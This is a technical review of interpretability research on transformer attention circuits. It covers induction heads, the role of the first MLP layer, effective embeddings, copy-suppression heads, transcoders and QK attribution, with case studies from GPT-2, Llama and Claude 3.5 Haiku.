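$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)\, d_n$$

Here $g_n$ is the neuron's gate vector, $u_n$ is its "up" vector, and $d_n$ is the direction it writes in. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1.

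If $g_n$ and $u_n$ were identical, the neuron's activation could never be negative. An input of 1 would give 0.73 and an input of −1 would give 0.27, so the average would be 0.5 even though the inputs average zero. If $u_n$ were equal to $-g_n$, the same inputs would give −0.73 and −0.27.

In the trained model, most pairs of vectors are only slightly aligned or opposed, but the neurons' average contributions still add up. The writing directions of neurons with a positive average activation tend to point towards one shared direction, and those of neurons with a negative average tend to point away from it. Multiplying by a negative activation reverses the writing direction, so both groups tend to push towards the shared direction. Of the 2,688 neurons in MLP0, 2,080 push that way, and the others cancel only 2 percent of the total.

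It takes 132 neurons to produce half of the constant and 649 to produce 90 percent, so someone who inspected MLP0 one neuron at a time would probably miss it. The same pattern appeared in models trained from other random starts, on German and Turkish, and on sequences of part-of-speech tags. In those models, the constant was 0.38 to 0.59 times the typical size of MLP0's output. A layer with random weights has a weaker version, at 0.19.

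### Transplanting and rebuilding the circuit

Fittschen and colleagues studied whether a model's early training helps it learn from new text. They took a trained model, replaced its embeddings, output matrix and tokenizer, and trained it on another 30 million words of English. It reached a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights.

To find where this advantage came from, they copied parts of the donor into a random model before training. They also gave those parts new random weights in the donor. The table shows the percentage of the donor's advantage that each model had after training.

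| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 15 | 59 |
| Layer 0 and 2 previous-token heads | 64 | 28 |
| Layer 0 and all 6 of these heads | 79 | 6 |
| Layer 0 and 6 random heads | 37 | 28 |

Transplanting only the six heads or only layer 0 helped little, but transplanting both helped far more than the sum of their separate effects. The transplanted layer 0 includes 12 attention heads as well as MLP0, so this result does not isolate the MLP layer's contribution. The earlier comparison of zeros with averages does that better.

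The team then built the circuit by hand, adjusting the random weights of an untrained model so that it contained heads that copy the current token, an MLP0 that writes a constant, two previous-token heads and four induction heads. They used statistics measured on the donor but copied none of its weights. Before any training, the induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, slightly better than the donor's.

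The hand-built MLP0 encoded no knowledge of particular tokens, so the circuit needed only a constant from it at the start, though training could have added token-specific output later. The advantage was temporary, since a randomly initialized model learns its own induction circuit within about 30 million words, and after 300 million words the donor's lead was about 1 percent. The detailed analysis covers one small model, and Fittschen and colleagues caution that larger models, or models with other position encodings, may work differently.

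GPT-2 can attend by position in its first attention layer, before any MLP layer has acted, so it does not need MLP0 for this. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits the attention scores in that layer into six terms, according to whether each side of the match came from a token embedding, a position embedding or the query's bias. The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are.

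The term that compares one token embedding with another is the QK table from the 2021 work. No MLP layer comes before this term, so it remains readable in a full model. One head links "iens" to "sap" and "al", the first parts of "sapiens" and "aliens", and links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues could identify heads that join the pieces of words and names like this without running the model.

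### The effective embedding

On the name-completion task, heads after the first layer of GPT-2 small depend on MLP0's token-specific output. When Wang and colleagues replaced that output with a constant, its average over similar sentences containing other names, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested more directly what later layers read. They subtracted each token's raw embedding from the stream after MLP0 had added its output. GPT-2 small's loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The model therefore needs almost nothing from the raw embedding after the first layer, although the 2021 tables are built from it.

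McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced the raw embedding with an effective embedding, the output MLP0 gives for a token when no information arrives from other tokens. A head's OV table becomes

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Researchers can calculate this table even though MLP0 is nonlinear. With attention removed, MLP0's input depends on a single token, so they can compute its output once for each of the 50,000 tokens and store the results. This does not work for later MLP layers, because their inputs mix information from many tokens in too many combinations to list.

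Balogh's linear replacements suggest that some models may not need this token-by-token calculation. In GPT-2 Large, a fixed matrix might replace much of what MLP0 does, and path expansion would then apply to that part again. A matrix would be a poor substitute in Pythia-2.8B, where replacing the first MLP layer did far more damage.

### Reading copying heads through MLP0

Wang and colleagues used a version of this method to check the heads that copy the right name to the output. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after MLP0, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and applied the final normalization. A head's copy score was the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. The three main name-copying heads all scored above 95 percent, while the average head scored below 20 percent.

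Two other heads lowered the probability of the names they attended to. After reversing the sign of the OV matrix, Wang and colleagues found copy scores of 98 percent for these heads, compared with 12 percent for the average head. The eigenvalue test from 2021 was also meant to detect copying, but it used raw embeddings. The newer test used vectors from real prompts, which contained MLP0's output and some context as well as the raw embedding, so it did not rely on weights alone.

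McDougall and colleagues studied one of the two suppressing heads, in layer 10, across ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The team called this copy suppression and looked for it in both of the head's tables.

If the head suppresses a token, that token's entry for itself in the OV table should be strongly negative. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, this entry was among the ten most negative in the token's column. The head's behaviour on real text matched the table fairly well. In 78 percent of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

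The QK table needed a different vector on each side. The head looks for a token that the model is currently predicting, so the team used unembedding vectors for the queries and effective embeddings for the keys:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

For 95.7 percent of tokens, the largest entry in the row was the token's match with itself. This match was much weaker with effective embeddings on both sides. By contrast, a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token had stronger matches when the queries used effective embeddings. The tables can therefore show whether a head is searching for the current token or a predicted one.

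McDougall and colleagues also used effective embeddings to study connections between heads. They multiplied the OV matrix of a name-copying head by the QK matrix of a later head, with effective embeddings at both ends. The resulting table shows how copying a name changes the later head's attention to that name. Suppression heads attended to the name more, and backup heads attended to it less. The 2021 work analyzed this kind of connection, called Q-composition, in the same way but with raw embeddings.

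The tables are a less reliable guide to how strongly a head attends. McDougall and colleagues took cases where the suppressing head was especially useful and kept only the part of each key along the token's effective embedding. Attention to the most attended tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. When they instead used a vector that had passed through all the earlier layers with almost no information from other tokens, the fall was 0.06. Later MLP layers therefore seem to change the token's vector further, and context probably accounts for some of the remaining fall.

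The explanation of the query side was also incomplete. Keeping only the head's copy-suppressing behaviour preserved 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions, but that test used the model's actual predictions to choose which tokens the head could suppress. A stricter test, which recalculated the attention using only the parts of the query that lay along the unembedding vectors, preserved 25 percent. Analysing the weights correctly identifies what the head does but doesn't reproduce how strongly it does so on a given text.

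Raw embeddings can still be useful for analyzing heads in later layers. Elhelo and Geva's OV tables for GPT-2 XL, for example, used them. The vector after MLP0 may still resemble the raw embedding closely enough for strong associations to show up. High copy scores through MLP0 do not by themselves show how raw embeddings would have scored.

### Tied embeddings as an explanation

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so $W_U = W_E^\top$. This is called weight tying. It limits what the direct path from token to prediction can do, because

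$$W_U W_E = W_E^\top W_E$$

is a symmetric matrix. The score for "Obama" after "Barack" must equal the score for "Barack" after "Obama". Each diagonal entry is also the squared length of a token's vector, which tends to make every token predict itself. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that a model with tied embeddings and no layers cannot fully capture which token follows which. An early MLP layer can get around the problem by giving each token a new vector, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that tying may be why MLP0 matters so much in GPT-2.

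Newer research supports part of this explanation. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that tied matrices resemble output embeddings, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) attributes this to the output side having more influence on the shared matrix early in training. The first layers of a tied model therefore start from vectors better suited to prediction than to input.

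*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* trained a small translator for each layer to convert that layer's residual stream into a prediction. In the early layers, the translated predictions were further from the final ones in a tied model than in an untied one, and the gap narrowed in later layers. This fits the idea that early layers have to re-encode the tokens, although the test does not single out MLP0.

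In *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024) examined a layer-16 head that turns an object into its category, such as "burger" into "food". Their 6.9-billion-parameter model was based on Pythia, whose design does not tie the two matrices. Adding the first MLP layer's output to the embedding gave better results than using the embedding alone. If tying were the whole explanation, the embedding alone should have worked just as well in an untied model. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because they give no figures for the improvement and their model used a modified form of attention.

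The model that Fittschen and colleagues studied was also untied, and its induction head still attended correctly when MLP0 output only a constant, which suggests the head could match tokens without a re-encoded vocabulary. But this model also had three strong token-copying heads in its first layer, used RoPE and was trained much less thoroughly than GPT-2, and any of these differences could explain the result instead. A better comparison would train tied and untied models that are otherwise identical and subtract the raw embedding after MLP0 in each. This test would also be relevant to current models, since *Kronecker Embeddings* lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B as untied.

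### Matching several tokens with one head per layer

To match the last $k$ tokens, as in the earlier example "x b c … y b d … x b", an induction head has to compare the $k$ most recent tokens with the $k$ tokens before each possible target. *What One Cannot, Two Can* compares several ways to build such a model:

| Attention layers | Heads per layer | Uses MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$ | No |
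| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 in the first, 1 in the second | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |

In the version without MLP layers, each first-layer head can copy the token at one particular distance, so matching more tokens requires more heads. The smallest version has one head in each layer, and an MLP layer between them replaces the second summarising head.

The first-layer head mixes the $k$ preceding tokens, giving each one three times the weight of the token after it. For $k = 2$, the summary at "c" in "x b c" is

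$$v = 0.25\,b + 0.75\,x$$

At the final "b", the model needs a summary in the same form that includes the current token, $u = 0.25\,b + 0.75\,x$. If the token before the final "x" is "w", however, the head produces

$$v = 0.25\,x + 0.75\,w$$

The MLP layer has to remove "w", increase the weight of "x" and add "b". It begins by identifying "w". The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total weight, so subtracting 0.5 from every token's entry and applying ReLU leaves only "w" above zero. Layer normalization then restores it to full strength. The rest is linear:

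$$u = 3v - 2.25\,w + 0.25\,b = 0.25\,b + 0.75\,x$$

The second-layer head can now compare this with the summary at every earlier position, and it finds the best match at "c".

No matrix could do the first step, which is to turn $0.25\,x + 0.75\,w$ into $w$ for every choice of $x$ and $w$. When $x$ and $w$ are the same token, the mixture equals that token, so the matrix would have to leave every token unchanged. Because it is linear, it would then leave every mixture unchanged too, and could not recover $w$ from a mixture of two different tokens.

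The construction uses fewer heads but needs high numerical precision. The most recent token in the head's summary has the smallest weight, and that weight shrinks by about two thirds with each additional token. At $k = 10$, it is about 0.00003. Two contexts that differ only in their most recent token therefore have almost identical summaries, and the second head needs very large scores to separate them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* handles this by letting the number of bits per parameter grow with $k$. That is acceptable in a proof, but it makes the method seem unsuitable for long matches in a language model.

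### Choosing which earlier tokens matter

An MLP layer can also make a match depend on a combination of tokens. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2024) studies synthetic sequences in which each token depends on a fixed set of earlier positions, such as the two immediately before it. The rule for choosing the next token differs between sequences, so the model must infer it from context.

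In their two-layer model, each first-layer head copies the token at one distance. The MLP layer multiplies copied tokens together to form features, and the second attention layer compares these features. For positions $i$ and $j$, the comparison before normalization is

$$\langle \phi(v_i), \phi(v_j) \rangle = \sum_{S} c_S^2 \prod_{h \in S} \langle v_i^{(h)}, v_j^{(h)} \rangle$$

where $v_i^{(h)}$ is the token that head $h$ copied to position $i$, $S$ is a set of heads and $c_S$ is a learned weight for that set. If one set has all the weight, the product is 1 when every token in the set matches and 0 when any of them differs.

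An attention-only head would normally add the scores from separate matches. Suppose it gives 3 points for each of two matching tokens, and the text has one position where both match and 20 where only one does. The full match scores 6 and each partial match scores 3, so the full match gets about half of the attention. If an MLP layer multiplies the matches instead, the full match still scores 6 but the partial matches score 0, and the full match gets 95 percent. An attention-only head could reach the same share by doubling its scores, so multiplication is not essential in this case. The two heads differ more when no full match exists, because only the additive head still favors partial matches.

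Chen and colleagues proved that training leads their model to favour the set of positions that maximises a particular measure. This measure increases with the information the set provides about the next token and decreases with the size of the set, because long matches are rare in a text of limited length. The set may omit some positions that influence the next token. When each token depends on only one earlier token, training produces the ordinary induction mechanism.

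The proof uses a simplified setup in which the MLP layer is a polynomial rather than a layer of ordinary neurons, each head starts with a slight preference for a different position, and the parts of the model train one after another. Chen and colleagues report similar results in experiments where they trained all the parts together. Still, attention heads could do some of the selecting themselves by attending only to the positions that matter.

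*What One Cannot, Two Can* covers training less fully. Its construction works for matches of any length, but its proof about gradient descent, the standard training method, covers only single-token matches and assumes that the MLP layer already works correctly. In an experiment with sequences that depended on three earlier tokens, the trained first-layer head spread its attention over those three, with the most weight on the oldest, as in the construction. This supports the account of the attention layer, but attention patterns cannot show whether the MLP layer isolates the oldest token as the proof describes.

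Both theoretical studies used synthetic sequences. In the English-trained model that Fittschen and colleagues analysed, the circuit matched only one preceding token, and MLP0 mainly contributed the constant. A similar experiment could test whether language models that favour longer matches use the theoretical mechanisms. If an MLP layer combines the tokens, replacing its output with its average should remove the preference for longer matches but leave single-token induction intact.

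## Induction on features instead of tokens

An induction head compares vectors, so it does not need a token to repeat exactly. In the two-layer attention-only models, the residual stream held little besides token identities, so comparing vectors was effectively comparing tokens. By the middle of a deep full model, earlier heads and MLP layers have added much more information, such as a word's meaning or its role in the sentence. A head there can use the same matching and copying to continue patterns whose words never repeat.

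### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues described three induction heads in their largest model, which had 40 layers. Two of them did more than repeat text.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying (layer 21) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation (layer 7) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copying head behaved like those in the small models. The translation head worked on text that appeared in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next. When a text repeats exactly, an induction head's attention advances one token at a time, but here it jumped back and forth because the languages order words differently and the tokenizer splits them into different numbers of tokens. Even when the head attended to the right word, it did not always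 directly raise the logit of the correct translation, which fits its low copying score.

To study the third head, the team made lines of text by filling four templates with random words, and labelled each line with its template's number. "January bird" follows the same pattern as "April fish", a month and then an animal, but shares a word with "grey bird", a colour and then an animal. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to the label of "April fish". On similar problems, it gave about 65 percent of its attention to correct labels, compared with about 25 percent if it had spread its attention evenly over all the earlier labels.

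Olsson and colleagues offered two explanations for why the same heads also copy random tokens. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general procedure, just as repeating an English sentence is a trivial translation from English to English. Or a head may copy literally when it reads token identities and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added. The researchers called their examples anecdotal and could not trace how the heads worked.

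### Making paths through MLP layers linear

Later researchers returned to the problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of features, only a few of them active at once:

$$x_i = \sum_p f_p(i)\, d_p + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $d_p$ is the direction of feature $p$, $f_p(i)$ is its activation at position $i$, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not reproduce. In *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features*, Olah explains that the 2021 work relied on eigenvalues because the team had no way to extract features. A head's QK and OV circuits can instead be described by the features they match, read and write.

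MLP layers need a further step. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, replaced each MLP layer of GPT-2 small with a transcoder, which takes the layer's input and predicts its output:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f$$

This has the same shape as an MLP layer, including the nonlinear function. But its training penalises active features, so few are active at a time and each tends to have a recognisable meaning. While feature $q$ is active, an earlier feature $p$ adds $f_p\,(w_q \cdot d_p)$ to it, where $w_q$ is row $q$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The factor $w_q \cdot d_p$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the active features form a graph with linear links, so path expansion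 works again.

A transcoder moves the MLP's nonlinearity into its features. Like the ReLU neuron that needed input from both heads, a transcoder feature can fall to zero when only one of its inputs is missing. The graph correctly adds up the contributions for the given prompt, but predicting the effect of changing an input still requires checking whether each feature stays active.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

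A path through fixed attention patterns does not explain why a head attended where it did. For that, researchers use QK attribution, which substitutes the feature sums for both vectors in the attention score:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_p \sum_q f_p(i)\, f_q(j)\; d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

The factor $d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q$ is the counterpart of an entry in the 2021 QK table, but for a pair of features instead of a pair of tokens. It depends only on the weights and the feature directions, while the activations depend on the text. If 100 features are active at each position, 10,000 pairs contribute to the score, and a researcher can sort them by the size of their contributions and read the largest. QK attribution splits the score according to what the features represent, whereas Franco and colleagues' method splits the same score according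 to which head or MLP layer supplied each part.

The terms with $\varepsilon$ are the part of the score that the features don't explain. They matter more here than in a simple sum because the score multiplies two approximations. If features captured 90 percent of what a head reads on each side, pairs of features would account for only 81 percent of the score.

Ge and colleagues applied the method to ordinary induction in GPT-2 small. Their text contained "WebM" and later "Web" again, after which the model should predict "M". The largest contributions to the induction head's attention score came from pairing "Web" features at the final position with "preceded by Web" features at the earlier "M". A previous-token head in layer 2 had supplied most of the "preceded by Web" features. The induction head then copied "M" features to the final position. One feature from MLP0's output provided 35 percent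 of the resulting "M" prediction feature's activation, and seven others provided another 33 percent.

This is the 2021 induction circuit in a model with MLP layers. It still uses K-composition between two heads, but many of the vectors they match and copy are outputs of early MLP layers instead of raw embeddings. The trace covers a single text and requires running the model. Still, a separate feature for each preceding token would explain why Merullo and colleagues found no dominant direction between two such heads.

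Not every feature has a simple label such as "Web". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested whether features in three models matched a coherent group of tokens. By its criteria, which depend on chosen thresholds, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models raised the logits of such a group. The paper also calculated from the weights how much each feature changes the queries and keys of the next layer's heads, and found that this effect is largest in the middle layers. A feature can therefore direct attention without corresponding to any token, and a table of token pairs would not reveal such a feature.

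### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used QK attribution to find out why. An earlier analysis from the same group showed that "Sally" features on the first "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally" at the end of the prompt, but it kept the attention patterns fixed, so it could not explain why the heads attended to that name.

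At the second "Aunt", the attention scores of the important heads combined a match that favoured any name with one that favoured the names of aunts and uncles. The literal induction rule would match a token preceded by "Aunt". The feature for an aunt's or uncle's name is broader, so in a text that also mentioned an Uncle Bob, matching on that feature alone might support both "Sally" and "Bob".

Kamath and colleagues tested the match by changing the strength of the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the chosen heads. When they removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This is good evidence that the match determined where the heads attended, because the OV circuits could still have copied "Sally" if the heads had attended to it.

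The intervention needed many heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's total. The researchers suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later ones compensate. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, the intervention needed fewer than half as many.

Kamath and colleagues also traced the first step of the circuit, in which "Sally" receives the information that "Aunt" came before it. The heads that do this matched a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title preceding a name" feature at "Aunt". The title feature is also active on words such as "Mr.". The previous-token head that Fittschen and colleagues analysed instead attended one position back whatever the tokens were. Position probably matters here too, because in a text with several titled names, matching these features would not be enough to identify which title belongs to "Sally". Kamath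 and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

When the text names "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two matches contribute independently:

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Match with "token after 'Mary'" | Match with "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | Weak | Strong |

A single direction on each side could not produce this pattern. Each entry would be a number for its row times a number for its column, so the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two. If both diagonal matches were strong, at least one of the cross matches would be strong too. The table therefore has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues also saw several other matches, including a general preference for names.

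The "Mary" match is literal induction, the other match uses a more abstract feature, and both add to the same attention score. This fits the 2022 suggestion that a head copies literally when it reads token identities and matches more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. On random tokens, the abstract features would have nothing to match, so only the literal part would remain.

Some heads use feature matches to check a statement instead of continuing a pattern. In a prompt about whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive in the first set and mostly negative in the second, so a version of the 2021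 test was still informative for these heads.

Kamath and colleagues present these as first case studies, and their labels for the heads apply only to the prompts they examined. Two features several layers apart can be linked through many paths. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are $13^5$, or 371,293, ways through five layers. To avoid this, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link passes through only one layer of heads. Unlike with transcoders, links through MLP layers are then not linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt in question. The alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors from layer to layer.

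Even so, errors stopped their analysis of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that heads attended to an option carrying a "correct answer" feature, but they could not establish how the model had computed that feature because the error terms obscured its inputs.

### Matching on sound and copying as before

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining one head across a wide range of texts and used it on the same model. To find induction heads, they measured prefix matching on ordinary text. Heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, antonyms, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and others matched the first item of one list with the first item of another.

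One middle-layer head matched words by rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the head attended from a later "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The table compares the main features involved with those in literal induction, where the current token A appeared earlier, followed by B.

| Part of the head | Literal induction | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|
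| Query | Current token is A | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | Token after A | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value | Current token is B | Current token is a line break |
| Output | Predict B | Predict a line break |

Only the first two rows differ in kind. The head matches a sound instead of a token, but its OV circuit copies the token it attends to, just as a literal induction head would. In this example, the 2021 account of the OV circuit still holds, and its account of the QK circuit holds once features replace tokens.

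Literal copying will not be enough for every abstract head. It works for line breaks because a line break is the same token whichever rhyme it follows. In translation, the word to predict differs from the word the head attends to, so the OV circuit or later layers have to do more than copy.

Another head in the model shows how a single QK circuit could support many matches. It selected the answer on multiple-choice questions and did similar things on other texts, such as picking out the relevant content in a dialogue. Its OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended position. Features that marked relevant content in different settings were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, though they had examined only a handful of examples and had no description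 precise enough to test.

### Copying words as whole units

Language models often cannot translate token by token, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have two kinds of induction head for this reason. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

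Feucht and colleagues looked for heads whose output carried information about more than the next token. They wrote prompts that repeated a sequence of random tokens ending in a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word's second appearance, they recorded each head's output. They inserted this output at the same position in another prompt, whose first half contained unrelated tokens, and measured how much it raised the probability of "ax" one step later. A head that copied only the next token should raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax". To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the next token's probability.

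Few heads ranked high as both token heads and concept heads. High-scoring token heads tended to attend to the next token, and high-scoring concept heads to the last token of the next word. Geva and colleagues had found that early MLP layers add facts about a subject at the subject's last token, so a head attending there can read much more than that token's identity. The experiments did not establish which layers produced the information that the concept heads copied.

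Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each kind of head with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, this had different effects on different copying tasks:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words, or giving synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

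The models still copied English words under both treatments because either kind of head can copy them. Without the top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it had copied exactly before, for instance replacing "in many cases" with "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form with the same meaning.

To see what the concept heads copy, the team recorded their outputs while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted these outputs into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child", so the outputs carried the meaning without determining the language. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. This result may explain why the translation head of 2022 had a low copying score even though it attended to the right words.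 That head may also have written a meaning instead of a particular word, which would have left later layers to choose the word in the right language.

Feucht and colleagues also combined the OV matrices of the strongest concept heads into one matrix that extracts meanings from the residual stream. When applied at the last token of "cardinals", this matrix produced words about sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. A 2021 OV table could not make this distinction because it has one fixed row per token. The OV matrices are also fixed, but the residual stream they are applied to changes with the prompt.

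The split between token heads and concept heads is not absolute. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7B also paid considerable attention to the ends of words, and some concept heads paid some attention to the next token. The separation was weaker for single-token words. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on by far the least text of the four.

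The studies found these heads in different layers. Luger and colleagues found literal copying mostly in early layers and looser matching in the middle. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mainly in early to middle layers and token heads scattered more widely, often in late layers. The 13-billion-parameter model fits the second pattern, with its translation head in layer 7 and its literal head in layer 21. The studies used different models and definitions, so there may be no general order.

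### Heads with more than one job

*HeadVis* describes an early head that had three unrelated jobs. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second part to the first. It did the same for parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attended from one line break to the previous one, which helped the model track line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs, and the jobs together accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw.

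When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs from individual examples had revealed this limit.

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small seem to perform several tasks. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed one case directly, a head in layer 10 that both copied digits and completed web addresses.

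Many of the features they found were for induction. In a two-layer model, for example, one became active when a token that had earlier preceded "board" appeared again. They found hundreds like it, each predicting a particular token. A literal induction head can copy almost any token, so an autoencoder splits its single procedure into many features. Luger and colleagues see this as a drawback of such methods, since one description of the procedure might be more useful than hundreds of features.

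The features helped to distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small that had appeared redundant. Head 5.1 specialised in longer matches. Its average attention to the right token was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 was already at about 0.7 with one match. Kissane and colleagues then took real examples of longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. Attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

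Wang and colleagues had shown that, in the name-completion task with sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store", the induction heads pass on a position signal about the repeated name, but they had not determined what the signal was. The autoencoder features suggested that it indicates whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra words but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 percent of the original outputs' contribution to the model's preference for the right name. The figure was 43 percent when the replacement outputs came from prompts in which only "and" had been changed to "alongside".

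These autoencoders are imperfect. Replacing a layer's attention output with its reconstruction kept between 76 and 99 percent of that output's reduction in the model's loss, depending on the layer. The autoencoders also describe only the heads' outputs, and the QK circuits remained unexplained.

Some functions may also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature in a replacement could use a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. However, Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any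 one head but clear when several heads are considered together.

### Why the other positions lose

QK attribution explains a head's score at one position, but the attention weight there also depends on the scores at all other positions, because softmax normalizes across them. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but someone still has to look through them by hand to find out why one position received less attention than another.

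Many of those pairs will be irrelevant. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that much of the variation in attention scores is among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero. A method that tries to reproduce all the queries and keys therefore uses much of its capacity on differences that have almost no effect. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts without using autoencoders. Their method also explains individual scores, but not how the softmax weighs them against each other.

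Induction heads often have several plausible positions to attend to. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum (2025) found that when the current token had several earlier copies, some heads attended more to the token after the latest copy and others to the token after the first. For some heads, attention also depended on what came before each copy. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* compared where the heads attended with a rule that uses only the length of the repeated sequence. In four out of five disagreements, no copy had a longer repeated sequence than the others, and the heads' attention depended on other content.

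Luger and colleagues found part of the reason why some positions receive less attention than others in one middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in the same country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The vectors for a country and its cities were somewhat similar in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's weights reversed this relation, giving a similarity of −0.47 between the country's query and the keys of its own cities, compared with about zero for other cities. The country's own cities therefore received less attention because the head lowered their scores.

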